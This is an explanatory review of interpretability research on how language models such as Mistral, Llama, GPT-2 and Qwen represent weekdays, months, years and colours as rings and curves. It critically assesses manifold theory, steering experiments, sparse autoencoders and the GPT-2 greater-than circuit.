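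A ring for the answer is harder to find. It appeared in layer 25 of Mistral only after the researchers subtracted everything that a regression could explain from the starting day and the duration separately. Even a model with rings for both the starting point and the answer may not compute the answer by rotating around a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama 3.1 8B adds months with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers.

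### The gaps between days

If the ring represents continuous time, points between Monday and Tuesday should represent times between them. In Mistral, tokens for "weekend" fall between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" falls between December and January. Engels and colleagues also gave the model phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday". In layer 30, "very early" moved each day towards the day before it, and "very late" moved it towards the day after.

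These results have other explanations, however. "Weekend" occurs in texts about both Saturday and Sunday, so a model could place it between them without any notion of continuous time. The effect of time of day did not hold up well when Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) retested it on Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved the days by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved the days about as far as clock times did.

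### A theory of distance along a curve

A continuous curve can have its values in the right order but with the wrong spacing between them. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a theory of what distances on such a curve mean. It defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For years, the distance is the number of years between them. For dates, it is the number of days by the shorter way round the calendar, so 31 December is one day from 1 January.

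Their theory needs two hypotheses. The first is that values and representations correspond one to one and continuously, so a small change in the date makes only a small change in the representation. If this holds, a line of years must form an unbroken curve and a cycle of dates must form a closed loop. These shapes may bend and may use many more dimensions than the feature itself has.

Bending may be useful because it lets a linear readout produce more kinds of signal. From a straight line of years, the readout can only produce quantities that rise or fall steadily with the year. A curve through several dimensions also allows a signal that peaks in the 1960s. Modell and colleagues suggest that models' representations curve for this reason, but this is a working hypothesis that they don't test.

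The second hypothesis concerns distance. Write $\phi(z)$ for the representation of the value $z$, scaled to length 1. For values that are close together, the cosine similarity of their representations should depend only on the distance $d$ between them:

$$\cos(\phi(z), \phi(z')) = g(d(z,z')^2), \qquad g'(0) < 0$$

The function $g$ can take almost any smooth form, as long as similarity falls with distance. The hypothesis requires the same $g$ everywhere, so moving one year from 1905 must reduce similarity as much as moving one year from 1995.

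From these assumptions they prove that lengths on the curve are proportional to lengths in the concept. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is two minus twice the cosine. Since $g(0) = 1$, for a small step this gives

$$\|\phi(z) - \phi(z')\|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

Every small step on the curve is therefore the same multiple of the matching step in the concept. Adding up the steps along a path $\eta$ through the concept, and along its image $\gamma$ on the curve, gives the theorem:

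$$L(\gamma) = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; L(\eta)$$

where $L$ is the length of a path. In words, if the journey along the curve from January to March is twice as long as that from January to February, then so is the corresponding stretch of the calendar. The straight-line distance between two representations has no such property, because the curve bends.

The theorem doesn't show that any model satisfies its hypotheses, and it rules out very little for a one-dimensional feature. A researcher who chooses the distance after seeing the curve can make almost any smooth curve fit, by defining the distance between two points as the length of the curve between them. The theory makes a real prediction only when the researcher fixes the distance in advance, or when the distance that fits is surprisingly simple.

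### Colours, dates and years

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on three concepts. For colours and dates, they used one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, which returns 3,072 numbers for each text. For years, they used the group of dictionary entries that Engels and colleagues had found in layer 7 of GPT-2.

To measure distance along a curve, they linked each representation to its nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the links on the shortest route between two points. The measured distance can be badly wrong if noise creates a link that acts as a shortcut from one part of the curve to another, and they note that researchers often have to remove such links by hand.

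| Concept | Model | Distance in the concept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 dates | OpenAI embeddings | days, the shorter way round | Pearson correlation 0.97 |
| Years 1900 to 1999 | GPT-2 small | number of years | right order, wrong spacing |
| Years 1900 to 1999 | GPT-2 small | difference in log(2019 − year) | Pearson correlation 0.99 |
| Colour names | OpenAI embeddings | angle on the colour wheel | "weakly plausible" |

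The dates from "1st January" to "31st December" form a loop, and distances along it closely follow the number of days between dates. Some of this agreement could come from shared words, since any two dates in January contain "January", which would place them near each other even if the model didn't represent the calendar. Shared words don't explain the order of the months, though, so the loop still reflects some information about the calendar. A stricter test would check whether 31 January is as close to 1 February as it is to 30 January.

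The colours form a loop that runs from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red, like the hues on a colour wheel. The names came from a survey by the web comic XKCD, and the researchers removed pale and greyish colours, some outliers, and names that did not obviously refer to a colour, such as those of fruits and gemstones. This filtering took out much of the variation in lightness and vividness, which are also part of full colour space. It left mostly strong hues, which form a ring in almost any description of colour, including amounts of red, green and blue. The result therefore shows that the embeddings put hues in the right order, but not that they represent colour as a wheel.

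For both dates and colours, the distances fitted only after the researchers reduced the embeddings to a few principal components. They say that the discarded components often show clear structure too, and suggest that similarity in meaning has much more structure than a single circle. Embedding models are also an easy case for the second hypothesis, because people use them to measure similarity of meaning by cosine. Two of the three tests therefore provide little evidence about the activations inside a model that generates text.

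The weekday and month rings in Mistral look like neat circles on the two components that Engels and colleagues plotted. Modell and colleagues plotted them in three dimensions and found that they also rise and fall along a third component, so the loops are considerably distorted.

### Years on a logarithmic scale

Modell and colleagues ranked the years in GPT-2 by their distance from 1900 along the curve. The ranking matched calendar order almost perfectly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.97 and a Spearman correlation above 0.99. But recent years were further apart than early ones, so the number of years between two dates was a poor guide to the distance between them on the curve.

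They therefore tried a logarithmic scale that measures each year by how long it is before 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2. On this scale, the distance between years $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a,b) = |\log(2019 - a) - \log(2019 - b)|$$

The distance from 1900 to 1909 is $\log(119/110) \approx 0.079$, and the distance from 1990 to 1999 is $\log(29/20) \approx 0.372$. A nine-year span therefore takes up about 4.7 times as much of the curve at the end of the century as at the beginning. Half of the curve's length covers 1900 to 1970, and the other half covers the remaining 29 years.

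The correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence for the logarithmic scale than it appears, because plain differences in years would still have a correlation of about 0.92 with distances along a curve that followed this scale exactly. Most of the agreement comes from the order of the years, and the rest from the choice of scale. Modell and colleagues also chose the logarithm after seeing that plain years did not fit, and they fitted it to a single layer of one small model. Any scale chosen this way would be open to the same criticism, but this one has only one adjustable number and there is a natural reason to use it.

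The reference year 2019 should not be taken literally. GPT-2's training data must have ended before its release, so the model had no access to the current date. 2019 is also hard to distinguish from other reference years, because distances on a scale that counts back from 2030 have a correlation of more than 0.99 with distances on one that counts back from 2019.

Sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, also suggest that the model represents recent years in finer detail. The smallest dictionary has one entry for all the weekdays, while the largest has a separate entry for each day and three more that respond to every day. Single years get their own entries much less readily. Only the largest dictionaries have more than a few, and these are mostly for recent years. Most entries for years cover ranges of years or patterns such as the starts and ends of decades.

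A plane fitted to the dictionary entries for years also puts entries that aren't about dates in rough chronological order. When researchers measured each entry's angle in this plane, an entry for Saddam Hussein came before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which came before one for Donald Trump. This resembles the date direction that probes find for names, but nobody trained it on people's dates. The order has odd errors, such as placing "medieval" at about the same time as "fascism", and the researchers labelled only entries they could date themselves.

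Newer models show something similar. *The Other Mind* found that several models rate years as if time were compressed away from the present. It also fitted a logarithmic curve to the activations of neurons that respond more to years than to plain numbers. In layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variance for past years. That layer fit best, so the figure overstates how well the curve describes the model as a whole. Still, the result extends the finding to a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small, using a different method.

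### Comparing candidate shapes

Instead of testing one shape and then adjusting it, a researcher can write down several candidates at the start and let them compete. This is the approach of Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. They compared seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and separate clusters with no order. Each shape specifies how far apart any two values should be. For a circle, with dates written as fractions $y$ of a year, the distance is

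$$d_{ij} = 2\sin(\pi \min(\delta,\, 1-\delta)), \qquad \delta = |y_i - y_j|$$

They then looked for a linear map $W$ from activations $x$ to three dimensions that reproduces these distances as closely as possible, by minimising

$$\sum_{i<j} \left(\|W(x_i - x_j)\|^2 - d_{ij}^2\right)^2$$

The researchers scored each shape by how far the mapped distances were from the intended ones, using activations left out of the fitting. They mainly studied versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and checked the results on Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion.

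The prompts described three people who did something at different times and ended with a question about one of them, such as who took a bus first. Tiblias and colleagues examined the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to give the name. Dates nearly always fitted a circle best, but when the question was who was born in spring, the same dates fitted clusters best in every model. Durations fitted a logarithmic line, with roughly equal steps from days to weeks, weeks to months and months to years. However, the durations in the prompts were spaced logarithmically, and they acknowledge that this may have produced the result.

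They conclude that models reshape their representations to suit the question. The clusters for seasons fit that conclusion well, but the circle for dates does not. Deciding who took a bus first requires January and December to be at opposite ends, but a circle puts them side by side. A line or a semicircle would suit the question better. The model seems more likely to have carried the circle over from the general meaning of the months than to have built it for the task.

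The shapes' scores were also very close. Tiblias and colleagues distinguished them by resampling their results 500 times, which can make a tiny difference statistically significant. They suggest that models may hold several shapes at once. A simpler explanation is that, as with the weekday probes, a linear map trained on the labels could arrange twelve unordered months in a circle, a semicircle or a line about equally well.

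The control with shuffled labels doesn't rule this out. For durations combined with starting dates, the real labels gave a relative error of about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.63 for shuffled labels. This shows that the activations contain the information but reveals little about its shape, because shuffling labels between prompts gives the same month different labels, which no map can learn. A better test would be to fit the map without one month and check whether that month lands in the right gap.

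The researchers also added noise to the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B at the last token of the date. Noise in as few as two of the dimensions they had found with their map made the answers worse, while noise in up to about 100 random dimensions made no detectable difference. The model therefore depends on a very small part of the activation for the date. However, the dimensions found with the map are ones that distinguish dates, so adding noise to them would make the answers worse whatever shape the dates formed there.

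Models also answered more questions correctly on tasks where the best shape fitted more closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.51. This held only for the three Llama models, the only ones that did better than guessing among the three names. The correlation mixes tasks and model sizes, so differences in task difficulty or model ability could account for much of it.

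## Steering experiments on years, weekdays and colours

A probe or a plot shows what information a researcher can read from an activation. Steering tests whether the later layers use that information, which even a high probe score can't establish.

Steering can mislead because it can put the model into a state that no text would produce, and the output from such a state may reveal little about how the model normally works. This matters most for points between known values. Swapping Monday's position on the weekday ring for Friday's moves the activation to a place the model already uses. But the ring is only a curve the researcher drew through seven points unless the positions between them represent times between the days.

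### Straight lines and curves

Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the average activations for two values, such as Monday and Thursday. Ordinary steering moves between them in a straight line, as $t$ goes from 0 to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1$$

To follow a curve instead, the researcher first fits a function $s$ that turns a position $u$ on the curve into an activation, and then changes the position steadily:

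$$\pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

The straight and curved paths have the same endpoints. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the paths also stay close together between neighbouring days, because the midpoint of the straight line is 0.90 from the centre. Between Monday and Thursday, the midpoint of the straight line is only $\cos(3\pi/7) \approx 0.22$ from the centre, where no day is much closer than the others, while the curve passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

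### Steering release dates

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, steered the release dates of songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, using the works that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, usually the year itself. Modell's *Manifold Probe* also learns the target. It looks for a smooth function $f$ of the release date $z$ that a linear probe can predict well from the activation $x$, by minimising

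$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda_w \|w\|^2 + \lambda_f \int f''(z)^2\,dz$$

The last two terms penalise large weights and functions that bend sharply. The function must also have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise $f = 0$ would give a perfect but useless fit. Once the method has the best function, it looks for the best one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A second regression then finds the direction $u_k$ in which activations shift, on average, as each function $f_k$ changes. The result is a curve:

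$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z)$$

For each date $z$, $\phi(z)$ estimates how far the activations for works from that date lie from the overall average, and in which direction.

Modell used 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020, half to fit the curve and half to test it. The best-predicted function was almost exactly the year itself, so the ordinary probe had already found the strongest signal. In layer 16, Modell also rotated the first five functions so that each concentrated on as few dates as possible, and the rotated functions roughly separated the decades. On test works, the probe predicted them with an R² between 0.34 and 0.44. The activations therefore contain some information about periods as well as an overall timeline.

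For the steering experiment, he took 1,400 test works, 200 from each decade, and gave the model a prompt about each one's release date. At the last token of the title, he added a multiple of the target year's point on a curve built from three functions:

$$x' = x + 100\,\phi(z)$$

He repeated this for every layer and target year, which came to 2,240 interventions per prompt. He measured success as the probability that the model completed the prompt with a year within two years of the target. For a target of 1985, any answer from 1983 to 1987 counted. Answers spread evenly over the 71 years from 1950 to 2020 would score about 7%.

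Steering moved the answers towards the target years, though Modell claims only "some success". It worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade in which the work came out. It became much less effective after layer 15 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. Both its success and the best layer also depended heavily on the target year. Steering rarely stopped the model from answering with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

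The probe's R² does not fall in the later layers, so the date is still easy to decode where changing it has no effect. Changing it probably fails there because the model has already copied the date to the end of the prompt, as with the weekday swaps, which stopped working at a similar depth. Someone who chose a layer by probe score alone could easily pick one where steering does nothing.

This is much broader evidence that the model uses its representation of dates than the earlier experiment on a single time neuron, which changed the predicted decade in three sentences. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the curve. Since $\phi(z)$ estimates the average shift for a given date, multiplying it by 100 should push the activation towards the right point on the curve but far past it. The experiment therefore tests whether each year has an effective direction, and a set of overlapping directions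 for different periods might work as well as a curve. Modell also left the work's original date in the activation. A stricter test would add $\phi(z_{\text{target}}) - \phi(z_{\text{original}})$ without scaling it, and compare the result with moving the same distance along an ordinary probe's direction.

### Steering hues

Colour is a better test of intermediate values than years, because there are real colours between any two hues. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B (2024) about 900 prompts of the form "The hex code … is for the color" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19 of 32. Plotted on their principal components, the activations form a bowl-shaped surface on which hue runs in a circle and lightness also varies.

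The researchers sorted the colours by hue into five to ten bins and averaged the activations in each. They then moved from one average to the next in short straight steps, roughly following the curve. At each step, they subtracted the average for all colours from the current point and added the result to the activation for a single base prompt. As they moved through the hues, the model's probabilities for "red", "orange", "yellow", "green", "blue", "indigo" and "purple" changed smoothly and predictably. They found similar changes for weekdays, years, ages and temperatures.

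So the position on the surface affects which colour the model names. But the researchers don't say how large the changes were or compare them with the effect of steering in a random direction. The smoothness is also less informative than it appears. A model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with a smooth function. Suppose that "green" leads "blue" by 4 points at one average and trails by 4 at the next, and that the lead changes steadily in between. Counting only these two words, the probability of "green" at five evenly spaced points is

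$$98\%,\quad 88\%,\quad 50\%,\quad 12\%,\quad 2\%$$

This smooth change would occur even if the model did not represent any colour between green and blue. For a better test, a researcher could take a hex code halfway between two hues and check whether its activation falls near the midpoint of the path. If it does, the model puts real intermediate colours there.

### Sparse autoencoders and curved shapes

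Bhalla and colleagues ran these steering experiments mainly to show that such shapes matter before asking whether sparse autoencoders can recover them. Ideally, an autoencoder would use the same set of about $k$ dictionary entries to reconstruct every point on a shape that occupies $k$ dimensions. The alternative is *tiling*, in which different entries cover different parts of the shape.

The researchers trained five types of autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. For each shape, they added dictionary entries one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of the variance the entries explained. The explained variance kept rising well after there were more entries than the shape had dimensions. The autoencoders preserve the shapes but spread each one over many overlapping and partly redundant entries, which the researchers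 call *dilution*. For years, some entries respond to the last digit, so they activate every ten years, while others respond to the decade. For weekdays, different entries cover different days.

This helps explain why steering with a single dictionary entry is often unreliable. If the entry covers only one stretch of a curve, turning it up pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. It also affects the search for new shapes. Engels and colleagues grouped entries that point in similar directions, but entries covering neighbouring stretches of a curve need not do so. Bhalla and colleagues got clearer groups from a statistical model of which entries tend to be active together and which avoid each other. With $s_i = 1$ for an active entry and $-1$ for an inactive one, the model gives each combination of entries the probability

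$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ accounts for how often an entry is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ for the direct link between two entries. Strong links of either sign suggest that two entries belong to the same shape, because entries that tile a curve tend to exclude one another. The comparison with other grouping methods used only three entries each for colours, weekdays and temperatures. The method then found groups for colour and temperature without labels.

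Dictionary entries for single weekdays don't show that a model stores the days as separate items, because autoencoders also split continuous shapes into separate entries. Testing whether the weekday ring is continuous requires steering the model's activations along it.

### A smooth path through the week

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They recorded the layer 28 activation at the last token, just before the model answers, and averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer. They then joined the seven averages with a *spline*, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that passes exactly through each average. On the first two principal components, the averages themselves formed a loop in calendar order,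 so the order came from the model's activations.

They built a second curve from the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities of the seven weekdays and of all other tokens combined. To measure the distance between two such sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, they used the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\|\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q}\|$$

A spline through these averages also forms a ring in calendar order, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to its answer.

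The researchers then steered from each weekday to every other, stopping at 50 points. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, an effect they call teleportation. In some tasks, unrelated tokens became more likely near the middle of the line than any single correct option.

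They measured how natural the outputs were by adding up the distances from the outputs at all 50 points to the nearest points on the output curve, so a lower score means more natural outputs. They also ran the experiment in reverse by choosing a path along the output curve, searching for activations that would produce it, and measuring how well those activations followed the activation curve.

| Measure | Weekdays, curve | Weekdays, straight line | Months, curve | Months, straight line |
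|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distances between activations with distances along the output curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Total distance of outputs from the output curve | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 1.09 |

In the reverse experiment, the activations found by the search matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for a straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves reflect the same underlying organisation of the concept, and that steering should follow a concept's geometry instead of a single direction.

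The results are good evidence that steering across the ring gives worse outputs than steering around it, but weaker evidence that the points between the days mean anything. A path that passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday will make the model answer "Tuesday" and then "Wednesday", whatever lies between them. The standard of naturalness has the same weakness, because the output curve between two days is also a spline that the researchers drew.

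The comparison also favoured the curve because the researchers replaced only the 64 largest principal components of the prompt's activation when steering along it, but replaced the whole activation when steering in a straight line. Some of the difference could therefore come from discarding information about the prompt. For weekdays, the difference is also small. A total of 0.93 over 50 points averages about 0.019 per point, which on this measure means an overlap of about 98% with the nearest natural output.

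### Steps between the days

Gupta and colleagues suspected that the changes were smooth because Wurgaft and colleagues had steered so close to the output. In their paper of October 2026, they changed the activation much earlier, at the weekday's token in layer 2. They used 20 ordinary sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", because a question about weekdays may force the model to settle on one of seven answers. Weekday names have 74% of the next-token probability when the model answers such a question, but only 2% after the ordinary sentences.

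They fitted a spline through the seven averages in the same way. If $a$ is the activation for a sentence about Monday, $c_{\text{Mon}}$ the average for Monday and $\sigma(u)$ a point on the ring, the steered activation is

$$x' = a + \sigma(u) - c_{\text{Mon}}$$

This keeps whatever is particular to the sentence and changes only the position on the ring. The researchers moved round the ring in equal increments and recorded how much the output at the end of the sentence changed. It barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays, like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother change. The staircase pattern also appeared when the researchers used Wurgaft and colleagues' questions and steered at the weekday's token in layer 2.

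The green and blue example helps explain how both results can be true. If later layers amplify the difference between the two scores from 4 points to 20, the probability of "green" a quarter of the way along rises from 88% to more than 99.99%, and the smooth change becomes a step. An early change passes through many more layers that can amplify it than a change at layer 28 does. Gupta and colleagues found that the contrast between the days and the gaps grew steadily from layer 3 to layer 31.

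They also measured sensitivity directly, using the Jacobian matrix $J$. Each of its entries gives the rate at which one number in the layer-28 residual stream changes when one number in the layer-2 activation changes. The overall size of the matrix,

$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2}$$

measures the typical effect of a small nudge in a random direction. The reason for measuring this is that earlier experiments had found activations from real text to lie on plateaus, where small nudges have little effect, with more sensitive regions between them. The researchers computed it at 56 angles round the ring and 17 distances from its centre. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven weekdays, and these zones of low sensitivity continued outwards beyond the ring like the spokes of a wheel. This fits Engels and colleagues' finding that Mistral's answer depends mainly on a point's angle.

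The table shows how many times more sensitive the models are between the days than at them.

| Direction of the nudge | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the space of the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The effect is large only along the ring, the direction that turns one day into another. Any network that distinguishes Monday from Tuesday is likely to respond most strongly near the boundary between them. The other rows are better evidence that the days are distinct states, but the differences in those rows are only 9% to 14% in Llama and disappear in GPT-2 XL.

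A model could represent time continuously and round it to the nearest day because the text requires a day, so steps alone would not show that the ring is discrete. Gupta and colleagues therefore also looked for inputs that would put an activation between two days.

### Time of day

The most obvious candidate is time. If the ring represented the whole week continuously, each hour would take up

$$\frac{360^\circ}{7 \times 24} \approx 2.1^\circ$$

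and moving from noon to midnight would shift a day by about 26°, halfway to its neighbour. The largest shift that the researchers found with clock times was the 6.3° mentioned earlier, though the shifts were at least in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported.

Llama 3.1 8B represents the hour almost independently of the weekday. For sentences such as "It was 7pm on Monday", the first principal component mostly separates the hours, and the second and third contain the weekday ring. The main direction for clock time is at 88° to the plane of the ring, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lies outside that plane.

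To find out which of these the model uses, the researchers gave it 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted, counting 625 ways of writing a time, including "7pm" and "19:00". They then moved the activation for the weekday by up to half a day along the ring. For comparison, they moved it the same distance in two other directions. One came from the difference between "late" and "early" phrases, with the part along the ring removed, and the other was random.

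| Direction of steering | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to half a day | less than 0.02 hours |
| Off the ring, towards "early" | 1.8 hours earlier |
| Off the ring, towards "late" | 1.1 hours later |
| Random | less than 0.03 hours |

If the ring represented the week continuously, steering by half a day along it should shift the prediction by twelve hours. The prediction changed by about a minute, no more than with random steering. This is the strongest single result against reading the ring as a continuous week. The off-ring result shows that the method can detect an effect, so a faulty test is unlikely to explain the lack of one along the ring.

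### Uncertainty and natural text

A point between two days might instead mean that the model is unsure which day applies. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the wording in five steps from always one day to always the other. They read the activation at the final full stop because the model has processed both days by then.

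As the sentence came closer to favouring the two days equally, the activations moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of round the ring. When the days were two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. Once the sentence favoured the second day, most activations lined up with that day's spoke and moved outwards again. An average over all the sentences would have fallen between the two days, where there were few activations. Five other sets of phrases, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern.

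Wurgaft and colleagues found a compatible result in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked it to add as many as 20 days, it was less certain of larger sums, and the answers formed separate rings for different levels of certainty. In both experiments, uncertainty changes the activation in a direction other than along the ring.

The result is least clear for neighbouring days, because their two spokes are too close together for the activations to separate cleanly. These are also the most important cases, since only neighbouring days have a moment in time between them. In addition, "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" describes two kinds of occasion, so there is little reason to expect a continuous calendar to place it at midnight.

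Finally, the researchers searched ordinary web text for examples that might fill the gaps between weekdays on the ring. They took 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday, and used about two thirds of them for the analysis. The gaps at first appeared full, because activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart.

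But the preceding text could have shifted all seven days together. To check, the researchers replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, averaged the seven activations and subtracted this average from each activation. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven clear clusters. The subtraction would not have hidden a rotation of the ring, because a rotation moves opposite days in opposite directions and these movements largely cancel in the average. The context therefore mostly shifts the whole ring and leaves the days in the same arrangement.

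However, the excerpts could not show every effect of context. English often puts the time of day after the weekday, as in "Tuesday night", and "night" cannot affect how a left-to-right model processes "Tuesday".

### Limits of the discrete reading

The staircase comes partly from the words the model can output. The model has a separate token for each of the seven weekdays but none for the points between them, so steering round the ring strongly changes the scores of the weekday tokens, even in sentences where they are unlikely to come next. When Gupta and colleagues excluded 14 weekday tokens from the output, the pattern became much weaker, but all seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens also showed the pattern. The tokens that followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekday vectors than those of random tokens were.

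Low sensitivity is also an imperfect sign that a state occurs naturally, because researchers don't yet know what causes the plateaus or whether every plateau marks a natural state. The choice of path between the days matters too, since many curves fit seven points. If the model had a continuous ring that bent away from the spline between the days, the spline could pass through sensitive regions because it had left the ring. Gupta and colleagues accept this but reply that anyone who steers along a fitted curve faces the same problem. The tests with clock times and web text depend less on the spline, because they measure where activations from real sentences fall.

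Even if the discrete reading is right, it may not apply to other concepts. There are only seven weekdays, and people rarely need a value between two of them, so learning one would help a model little. But text and web code contain many shades between green and blue. Gupta and colleagues leave colour for future work. Repeating their sensitivity test on Llama's hues would show whether the zones of low sensitivity cluster around colours with common names or whether the model responds evenly around the whole hue circle.

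## How models compute with years and months

Steering shows that an activation affects the answer, but not what the later layers do with it. To find out, researchers look for a *circuit*, the set of attention heads and other components that carry out a particular computation. The search also tests whether the model calculates with the rings and curves described so far.

### Choosing a later year

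Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, continues prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32", so any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible next token. With $s$ for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of the ending $y$, they scored the model by the *probability difference*:

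$$\sum_{y>s} p_y - \sum_{y\le s} p_y$$

Over 10,000 prompts, the average was 81.7%. If the model gives nearly all the probability to two-digit numbers, about 91% of it goes to later years. The probabilities fall again 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because wars and dynasties in the training text rarely last longer.

To find the components responsible, the researchers paired each prompt with a copy in which the start year ended in 01. They then fed one component the activations from the copy and ran the rest of the model on the original prompt. If the original start year was 1732, a component that normally makes years after 1732 more likely would now do the same for years after 1701, so the model would make more mistakes. They could also restrict the change to one route through the network, such as from one MLP straight to the output. This separates a component's direct effect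 from its effect through later layers.

The search picked out a handful of attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11. The researchers converted each component's output into scores for the possible next tokens, which suggested the following division of labour:

- The attention heads look back at the start year and copy it to the end of the prompt. On their own, they would make the model answer "32".
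- The MLP in layer 8 mainly passes information to the later MLPs.
- The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of all the endings above 32.
- The MLP in layer 11 raises roughly the first 50 years after the start.

When only this circuit received the original prompt and the rest of the model received the 01 copy, the probability difference was still 72.7%. When the inputs were swapped, it fell to −36.6%. It was negative probably because the circuit now favoured years soon after 1701, many of which come before the start year in the original prompt.

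No single neuron in these MLPs can make the comparison. Each neuron raises some endings and lowers others in a fixed pattern, and the start year only determines how strongly it does so. The combined score for an ending $y$ is

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i a_i(s)\,w_i(y)$$

where $a_i(s)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ for start year $s$, and $w_i(y)$ is its fixed effect on ending $y$. A cutoff that moves with the start year has to come from many such patterns added together. In layer 10, the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons already give a rough version of it, and the top 100 or 200 give a sharper one.

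In the first two principal components of the activations entering these MLPs, the start years lie in order along a curve. When Hanna and colleagues removed those two components, performance hardly changed. They also removed all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output, and the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The order of the years may therefore contribute little to the comparison. A model could compare years without it by recognising each start year separately and learning which endings to make more likely for each one.

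Later studies support the main parts of the circuit. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used a different method and again found a path from the start year through head 1 in layer 9 to the MLP in layer 10. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) selected heads automatically and kept all the MLPs. Its small set of heads scored 0.761, compared with 0.768 for the heads Hanna and colleagues found by hand.

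Larger models do the task even better. According to *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B each give a valid ending as their top answer 99.6% of the time. All three have heads that attend strongly from the end of the prompt to the start year. This makes those heads only candidates for computing the answer, because a head can attend to a token without affecting the output.

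### Where the same circuit gives wrong answers

The circuit works on more than one kind of sentence. When the researchers disabled everything outside it, the circuit recovered 98.8% of GPT-2's performance on prompts about events that started in one year and ended in another, and 88.9% on prompts about price ranges, such as "from $1732 to $17". On lists of increasing years, it recovered 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% when they added another MLP and two attention heads.

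GPT-2's circuit for completing a year with a larger number also operates when a smaller number is needed. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 assigns more probability to endings above 32, although the war must have started earlier. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which count down. Researchers traced both mistakes to this circuit, which produces the right answers for ordinary dates. For "1732 is smaller than 17", where a larger ending would be correct, GPT-2 uses other components and repeats "32".

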